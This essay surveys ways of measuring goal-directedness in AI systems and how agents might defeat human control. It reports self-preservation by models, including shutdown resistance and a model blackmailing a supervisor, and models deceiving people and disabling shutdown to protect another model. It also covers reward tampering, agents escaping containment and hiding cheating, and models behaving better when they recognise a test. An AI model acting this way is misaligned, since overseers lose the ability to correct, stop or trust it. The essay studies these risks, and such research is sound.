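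Further interventions separate goals from means. If an intervention stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no later effects in the diagram that would explain why the mouse responds to changes in the cheese's location, so the procedure marks getting the cheese as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions. One demanding assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, which requires the agent to know about the intervention.

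Whether an ordinary machine counts as an agent depends on whether one includes the process that produced it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, most programs trained by reinforcement learning keep a fixed policy after training and adapt only if they are retrained. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but generally not the program it produces. A language model is harder to classify because it may adapt without retraining, for example by switching tools when a user tells it that two of them have swapped functions.

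The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter puts in the diagram, a point Abel and colleagues used in their argument about frames. Kenton and colleagues illustrate it with actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design in which the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If the diagram includes the critic's predictions, the procedure finds two agents, a critic that tries to predict accurately and an actor that tries to get a high prediction. If the diagram includes only the action, its effect on the world and the reward, the procedure finds one agent, which pursues reward. Both descriptions are accurate. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system had no incentive to influence the world. More generally, if the diagram omits a real goal, the procedure labels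 whatever leads up to it as the goal.

These choices matter for safety claims. Recommendation systems can earn more clicks by nudging people toward extreme views, because those views make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and others proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user as they were before seeing its recommendations, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user's opinions. Their diagram seemed to show that this was safe. Kenton and colleagues added mechanisms to the diagram and showed that safety depends on how engineers build the user model. If they build it from records of past clicks, as is common, the model already reflects how people change when they see recommendations. The recommender's policy then adapts to how its content influences people, which makes that influence goal-directed. The original diagram is the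 same whether engineers build the model this way or in a safer way, so it can't show whether the recommender is safe.

The procedure can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot share a single goal, it counts them as one agent, although they know different things and act separately. It also requires someone to change how the world works and make sure the system learns of the change, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere.

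### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' procedure sorts systems into agents and non-agents but does not measure how strongly any of them pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of this called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Calculating it requires the system's policy, or a sample of its behaviour, and a candidate goal written as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

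For every level of success at the goal, there is a policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Such a policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. In a single choice, it picks each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *β* × (the option's expected utility). At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and as *β* grows the policy picks the best option more and more reliably. MEG is the accuracy of whichever of these policies predicts the system best, minus the accuracy of guessing at random. For a choice among *n* options,

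MEG = max over *β* of the average of [ln *π_β*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *d* is the option that the system chose and *π_β*(*d*) is the probability that the model policy gave it. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes toward it a fraction *p* of the time. The best value of *β* makes the model policy go toward the cheese exactly as often as the mouse does, so the formula becomes

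MEG = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

A mouse that goes toward the cheese 50% of the time scores 0. At 90%, the first two terms add up to −0.325, and adding ln 2 (0.693) gives a score of about 0.37. At 100%, the score is about 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. Scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.69 nats is about one bit.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because a negative *β* predicts its choices just as well. This makes some sense, since steadily avoiding cheese is no more likely to be an accident than steadily finding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance. Task length also affects the score. Ten two-way choices allow up to 6.9 nats, so a system can score higher on a long task than on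 a short one without being any more single-minded. MEG is best read as the amount of evidence that a system pursues the goal, and a longer task can provide more evidence.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which a program has to get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes pushes it one square closer to the drop. As they made the program's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four, and trained a program to do each version perfectly. The score for the official goal fell as the target grew, because more policies would have done well anyway. But the score stayed high when they used a small neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the program's behaviour. The program always headed for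 the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behaviour better.

A safety team would often want to search for an unknown goal, but the choice of variables is then critical. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly that, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be pointless. If the experimenter leaves out the variable that the system is really steering, the score can be misleadingly low. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) also reflects only the situations that a system actually meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can have scores that are arbitrarily far apart if that move takes them to different parts of the world.

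One of their theorems helps detect goals about the distant future. If a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state of the world, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. A monitor therefore doesn't have to wait until next week to find evidence of the goal.

### Measurements on language models

Most benchmarks for AI agents measure skill. For example, a standard navigation score in Lassiter and Bent's survey gives full marks for reaching a target by the shortest route, fewer for a longer route, and none for failing to arrive. A low score could mean that the system can't find its way or that it isn't trying very hard.

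Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has for a goal that it has been given. The score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

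To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each ability separately and then simulated the whole task using those results. In their simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm. It scores 0.5 because its average is halfway between the other two. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

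Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attempted four tasks with three, four or five blocks, and each task was run 30 times. Besides building the tall tower, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, first by naming an arrangement and then by building it. During building, 20% of their actions were changed at random, and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions. The last task combined all of these.

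No model was fully goal-directed on either task that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed this gap but did not close it. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers anyway. The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In a separate test of persistence, a tower fell once it reached a set height, and the model could then give up or start again. When Everitt and colleagues compared the models' average heights in this test, the order was the same, except among the Gemini models.

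That consistency suggests the score measures something about the models and not only the tasks. But it measures effort toward the goal in the prompt, and companies may also have trained these models to answer briefly and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those aims effectively, so a low score doesn't show that it has little agency. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the individual scores are a poor guide to current systems.

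Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behaviour and its internal workings in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published, navigate mazes written as text. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to dense walls. On a set of test mazes, 97.3% of the model's moves were the best available on the smallest grids, and 78.7% were on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and finish, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on quirks of layout.

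In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. If they are right, training had left the model with something like a goal of its own, which the task mostly but not fully suppressed. The model also succeeded less often on the two-route mazes with the useless key (71.4%) than without it (75.5%), but with about a hundred pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance.

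The experimenters trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity just before it began to reason. This probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average it placed both the model and its target within two squares of their true positions, even in the largest mazes. An average of 57.9% of the model's bad moves would have been good moves in the maze as the model seemed to represent it. A fully goal-directed system can still make bad moves if it represents the maze incorrectly, and behaviour alone would not show whether a bad move came from that error or from a lack of goal-directedness.

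The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. An open grid often has two equally good moves out of four, so some bad moves would look good on almost any reconstructed map. The true maze predicted the model's moves better overall than the single most likely reconstruction, although the reconstruction did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the model and target. When they altered the model's internal activity, its choice of moves changed only if they altered all the layers at once. They found information about the goal inside the model, but did not show that the model used the information in the places where the probe found it to choose its moves.

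### Whether an objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They direct most of their criticism at MEG, starting with the odd case of a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering is indistinguishable from the best possible search. The same problem arises for a stone that wants cheese but can't move. MEG gives zero in these cases, which is a reasonable answer for a goal that the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede this, and consider these technical problems easy to fix.

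The argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Each description fits everything the mouse has done so far, and adding one more condition to a goal always produces another candidate. Experiments can eliminate some candidates, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. But some finer distinction always remains untested, and someone has to decide which distinctions matter.

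They also argue that the formal models leave out other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has reason to consider what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. Methods exist for analysing such situations, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An AI system that deals with people and other AI systems is always in this kind of situation.

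They argue that looking inside a system does not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than they suggest. Two networks can do the same thing with their internal units in a different order, which makes it particularly hard to identify the task from the raw weights of separately trained networks. Arghal and colleagues instead used the activity of a single network and were able to work out where its target was.

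Even a successful internal probe might not settle what a system's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow. If all the yellow things in its world are cheese, it is searching for cheese, though nothing inside it represents cheese as such. Its goal therefore depends partly on its surroundings. They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model used to study it, not a property inside the system. They would prefer to observe AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents.

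Simulations don't avoid the problem entirely, because someone still has to decide what to simulate and which behaviour to worry about. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them and apply them only where those assumptions are reasonable. That may be enough for safety, because a developer rarely needs to know all of a system's goals and more often needs to know whether it acts to achieve a specific one. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a language model running on a server tries to stop people from using administrator access to reach its weights. A developer can name that outcome in advance and test every new version with the same tasks and variables. If the score for blocking administrators goes up after a change in training, the developer has learned something about the change, whether or not the model "really" has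 that goal. A score that stays at zero is less reassuring, because the model may be pursuing an outcome that nobody thought to measure.

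## How an agent can defeat the people controlling it

A language model that stops administrators from reaching its weights poses a problem that wind and heat loss don't. Wind can push an airliner off its descent path, but it doesn't react to the autopilot's corrections, so engineers can measure how strong gusts usually are and design a controller to cope with them. This approach is less reliable when the controlled process can model its controller. In the oversight loop, the machine is part of the controlled process, and a capable machine may be able to predict what its overseers will notice and how they will respond. If it also has a goal that their corrections would frustrate, it can choose actions that keep them from correcting it, so the overseers face a disturbance that adapts to what they do.

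An agent could attack any part of the control loop. It could mislead its overseers by filing false reports or behaving well only during inspections, persuade them that nothing needs correcting, or disable the off switch. Ordinary safety measures are also less effective against an agent than against random faults. A second independent alarm helps because two alarms rarely fail together by chance, but an agent with information about both could disable them together.

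### What an agent needs in order to resist

Few machines could defeat the people controlling them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The system must outperform the best people at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It must plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It must also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict the results of resisting a shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could, and would use those predictions in its plans.

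Of the machines compared earlier, only the tool-using agent comes close to being able to defeat the people controlling it. AlphaGo with its search program plans extremely well, but it models only the game of Go. A chat model may know a lot about off switches but have no way to interfere with one.

### From a goal to an instrumental goal

These conditions give a machine the ability to resist its overseers but not a reason to. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give it one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises his argument with Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even a robot that doesn't care about its own survival may avoid shutdown, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once switched off. Staying switched on is then an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because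 it helps with many others.

The content of a machine's goal hardly affects whether it has a reason to avoid being stopped. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth *V* to the machine, and that people will stop it first with probability *q*. The expected value of trying is then (1 − *q*)*V*. An action that lowers *q* by *d* adds *dV* to that, whether the goal is coffee or a cure for cancer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accordingly treats human override as a disadvantage under any goal. But the machine gains overall only if *dV* is greater than what it loses by taking the action, which this calculation doesn't determine.

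The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the list of instrumental goals in 2012. Besides self-preservation, his list includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many if not all of these are ways of having power, since a machine that is off, for example, has no power to do anything.

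Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this informal argument into theorems. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite list of states, and each action leads from one state to another with known probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much future reward counts. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal policy could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

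POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V\**(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in state *s*, and *V\**(*s*, *γ*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from *s*. The fraction in front converts a total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that is off stays in one state forever, where the average reward is 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A machine that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so this machine's power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 0.9.

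The theorems about shutdown rely on a counting argument. If a machine must end up permanently either off or in one of three rooms, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to those outcomes. Being off gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so an optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for machines that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, one move may lead to a ghost and a single "game over" state, while other moves leave thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible."

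That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and they seldom have complete information about the state they are in. The count treats every reshuffling of the rewards as equally likely, although designers try to choose rewards that produce good behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledge all of this. The result also depends on how the modeller defines the states, since shutdown would be optimal more often if the model included many different ways of being off. The model also has no overseer, only a shutdown state that the machine can enter or avoid, and Turner and colleagues leave open when a power-seeking policy would take power from anyone else.

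Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the result to trained systems. They assumed that training determines a system's rewards only in the situations it met during training, and that every reward function consistent with its training is equally likely elsewhere. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, most of those functions give more reward for continuing. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the assumption is implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one before. Current AI systems also generalise from the features of familiar cases, so a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests would probably honour unfamiliar ones.

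### The off-switch game

In practice, a person decides whether to shut the machine down, and the machine can learn something from that decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this with a simple game. A robot's only aim is to benefit its human overseer, but it doesn't know how good the action it is considering would be for them. It can act at once, bypassing the overseer; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the overseer to either allow it or switch the robot off.

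Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −6 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, which is no better than switching off. A perfect overseer would allow the action if it was worth +4 and block it if it was worth −6, so deferring yields

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4.

The robot therefore does best if it leaves the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never loses by deferring to a perfect overseer, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be good or bad. If the overseer switches it off, the robot learns that the action would have done harm. If the robot instead treated the switch as a random event, deferring would never beat the better of its other two options.

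A robot that is certain the action is worth +4 learns nothing from the overseer's decision. It gets 4 whether it acts or defers to a perfect overseer. If the overseer wrongly blocks one good action in ten, deferring yields 3.6 on average, so the robot loses 0.4 by leaving the switch alone. The table adds a robot that is 95% sure. The fallible overseer in the table makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

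| Robot's belief about the action | Overseer | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +4, 40% chance of −6 | Perfect | 0 | 2.4 |
| 60% chance of +4, 40% chance of −6 | Fallible | 0 | 1.92 |
| 95% chance of +4, 5% chance of −6 | Perfect | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 95% chance of +4, 5% chance of −6 | Fallible | 3.5 | 3.39 |
| Certain of +4 | Perfect | 4 | 4 |
| Certain of +4 | Fallible | 4 | 3.6 |

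With the fallible overseer, the robot does better on its own once it is more than about 93% sure that the action is good. As it learns what people want, it has less reason to defer to them. This can be the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But the calculation uses the robot's own confidence, so a robot that is wrongly sure of itself will bypass its overseer just as readily as one that is right.

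Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their game the overseer is the robot's only source of information about what is good. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on five statistics. But every version assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the overseer, and a robot with some other aim would treat the switch purely as an obstacle.

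### The case against generalist agents

Bengio and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably give a machine the right aim. Goal misspecification occurs when people state a goal in a way that permits something they didn't want. Even if they specify the goal well, the system can learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad gives an example of each in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). A program rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, ignored the chests and kept collecting keys when keys were plentiful.

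Bengio and colleagues are particularly worried about reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the process that rewards it. They cite a theoretical result by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne that the best way for a system to maximise reward, if it is able to, is to tamper with the reward and then protect itself so that the reward keeps coming. Anyone trying to repair the reward process would threaten that strategy. One leading developer has already observed a model making unsuccessful attempts to tamper with its reward.

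The danger comes from combining these faults with general ability. A system that plans only chess moves can have a badly specified goal without harming anyone. A generalist agent with such a goal could use persuasion, programming and knowledge of how its overseers work, and could run many copies of itself that exchange information quickly. Bengio and colleagues add that a system might learn a drive to survive by imitating people, even without reinforcement learning. They don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but argue that when an outcome could be extremely severe and its probability is unknown, the precautionary principle calls for avoiding the experiment. They propose building predictors without goals instead.

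### How much follows from having a goal

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow thinks Bostrom confuses what is useful to have with what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, resources might be useful to a machine that is still better off not seeking them. If its only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery.

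To test the argument, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with desires picked at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. In a choice among three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one. Gallow does find that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires and acts that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better technology.

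Gallow shows that the bias toward more choices, which resembles the result that Turner and colleagues proved, can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so a randomly selected Sia is likely to play. One reason for the different conclusions is that Gallow lets Sia care about the acts themselves, so she might prefer calculating digits of *π* to taking a break to overpower humanity. Many of the formal models consider only where an agent ends up.

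*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. This challenges even the bias toward preserving one's desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Tarsney defends part of the original argument by showing that power is a convergent goal on several definitions. But he also shows that no such definition can rank all of an agent's options, so knowing that agents tend to seek power often won't help predict what they do. It helps more if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

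Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that machines would pursue power without such restraint. Examples like the key-collecting program come from very simple systems. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, even that model, by then far from the best available, gave sensible moral reasons for refusing. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, since it can describe the right action and then do something else.

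Randomly chosen desires are a poor guide to the machines people build, whichever side of the argument uses them. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent usually can't finish a task while it is off. The milk-fetching machine has some reason to keep people from stopping it on the way to the shop, even though it has none to take over the world. Gallow's criticism therefore weakens the claim that almost any agent would seek great power more than it weakens the claim that an agent in the middle of a task may resist interruption.

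Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about this more limited case in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably act to stop anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk because it wants to eat it, but drops it when told to. The command can change what the dog wants. Similarly, a request to shut down can warn an agent that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it too works only if the agent cares enough about what people want.

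### Experiments on shutdown

By 2025, researchers could test whether working systems resist shutdown. In the most comprehensive study Thorstad found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

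Those models had instructions to finish the problems and none to accept shutdown, so they may have resisted because they were following instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

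Researchers at Google DeepMind followed this up with three leading models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained how to comply. They also stopped when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A system trying to survive should have resisted more after being told that, so confusion about conflicting instructions better explains these models' resistance. This is only partly reassuring, because someone stopping a machine in an emergency may not have time to write clear instructions and explain the reason.

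In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It used information about its overseer to influence the overseer's decision, which is the adaptive disturbance that the theory describes. But the experimenters had supplied both the threat of shutdown and the compromising information. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews this and similar work and attributes the behaviour to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. Chin stresses that the evidence comes from tests designed to provoke the behaviour.

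Self-preservation doesn't explain everything that models do in such tests. In a working paper reported on by Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model, and the researchers said this behaviour included deceiving people and disabling the shutdown. Another model's survival doesn't obviously help a model finish its own task, so the seven may have been imitating the loyalty between people in the texts they learned from. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes isolating self-preservation from such influences by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions.

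### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents caused serious incidents outside staged shutdown tests. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, reports in general terms that agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. Some of their actions would have been crimes if people had committed them. The evaluation organisation METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed a wider set of cases and found that loss-of-control incidents were getting worse.

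Bengio attributes the behaviour to how developers train the models. A model first learns to imitate vast amounts of human writing, much of it by people pursuing goals, and self-preservation is a common theme in it. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for getting right answers, completing tasks with tools and pleasing human raters. After training, the model keeps acting as though it could still earn rewards, and a larger model trained for longer is better at finding actions that would earn them. Training may have reinforced deceiving a rater or getting around a restriction if that earned a higher score. Bengio says that words like "seek" are shorthand for this process and imply nothing about consciousness.

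Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses, and the incidents alone can't establish them. Still, an agent that hides its cheating interferes with the information its overseers receive, whether it learned to do so from human examples or from its rewards. It can do this without a drive to survive or any interest in power beyond what the task requires. He expects such behaviour to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change the principles they use to train them.

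### Changing conduct without removing agency

It may be possible to train an agent to be less inclined to resist control without removing its agency. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained programs to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the game last longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning programs often learn to press the button because more time can mean more coins. Cullen and colleagues designed a reward to give programs no preference between longer and shorter games, but still make them collect as many coins as they could in the time they had. The trained programs came close to the best possible score on both counts.

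These programs still pursue a goal, but the prospect of achieving more by running longer no longer gives them a motive to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that this motive is often useful. Suppose a game lasts two moves, or five if the program presses the button, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary program would press the button and collect both, but one trained to be neutral would press it only about half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offered. Results from small grids also don't show that the method would work on a capable generalist agent. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

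Success would also be harder to measure in a model that can recognise a test. Suppose a language model breaks its restrictions in 40% of test scenarios before retraining and 3% afterwards, but has also become better at telling tests from ordinary use. A safety test is a sensor in the oversight loop, and a model that recognises the test can respond to being measured. If the retrained model behaves better when it suspects a test, then 3% underestimates how often it would break its restrictions elsewhere. Researchers could check by comparing its behaviour when it does and doesn't suspect a test, but the better it is at recognising tests, the fewer cases they will have where it doesn't suspect one.

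## Ways to lower agency, and how it returns

A program trained to be neutral about shutdown is still an agent. Some designers would instead remove something that agency depends on, such as feedback, the ability to act or a long planning horizon. Each removal makes the system less useful in some way. What was removed can also return, usually because someone connects the system to other software or follows its advice without checking it.

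### Cutting feedback

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley proposes cutting feedback so that an AI system could improve only if a person improved it. The restriction would probably be a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Worley guesses that this might make people 20% safer, but gives no calculation.

Worley also lists five problems with the idea. No physical system is completely open-loop, because nothing can fully isolate its inputs from its outputs. Two or more open-loop systems can combine into a closed-loop one. A system can be open-loop at one level and closed-loop at another, like a language model whose weights stay fixed while its memory changes what it does. A closed-loop AI could appear open-loop until it was too late to control. And people will keep improving open-loop AI, which could make it dangerous.

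Open-loop parts can easily be combined into a system with feedback. For example, a website could let a householder type in the room's temperature and get back the word "on" or "off". The website makes the same comparison as a thermostat but receives no information about whether anyone adjusts the furnace. A second program could read the word and switch the furnace on or off without measuring anything. Neither program has feedback, so an inspector who examined each one separately would find nothing to restrict. But if a thermometer supplies the temperature to the website and the website sends its answer to the second program, the combined system has feedback and works as a thermostat.

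Reynolds, who objected that industry already relies on closed-loop AI, would define a closed loop more narrowly, as one in which an evaluation of the output against some objective comes back as input. A chatbot that only rereads its own words would not qualify. He also said that since the mid-1990s control engineers have handled the risk by keeping the feedback but limiting how far, how fast and in which direction the controller may move a setting. For example, a controller might be able to open a valve by at most 2% a minute and never beyond 80%. This works well when engineers can list every setting in advance, which they can't do for a language model that writes its own commands.

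Another commenter complained that Worley's proposal gets its safety by crippling the technology. Worley agreed, and said that most AI safety policies do the same. In the same discussion, Worley suggested a milder version, which would minimise how much feedback an AI can respond to. By that standard, a language model with no memory between questions would be safer than one that keeps notes, even if neither is strictly open-loop.

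### Answering without acting

Another way to lower agency is to let the system work out what to do but have people carry it out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a "tool" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was criticising the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent.

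His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. According to his objection, reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely side effects and other good options. Wherever programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can write a program that reports the result without acting on it.

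Karnofsky distinguished tools from "oracles", question-answering systems that other writers had proposed. He thought those writers usually pictured an agent locked in a box, or an agent whose goal was to answer helpfully. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises several dangers of oracles covered in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An oracle that aims to answer correctly might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Karnofsky's tool has no such aim. It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

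Checking the answers is still difficult. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary may leave out the one drawback people would care about, or describe a plan in the most attractive way. Users also check less as they come to trust a tool. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection pointed out that to score a plan, a tool has to predict its consequences, which could mean what happens if people carry out the plan or what happens if the tool displays it. If the score covers the effects of displaying the plan, a search for the highest score can favour plans that persuade the reader.

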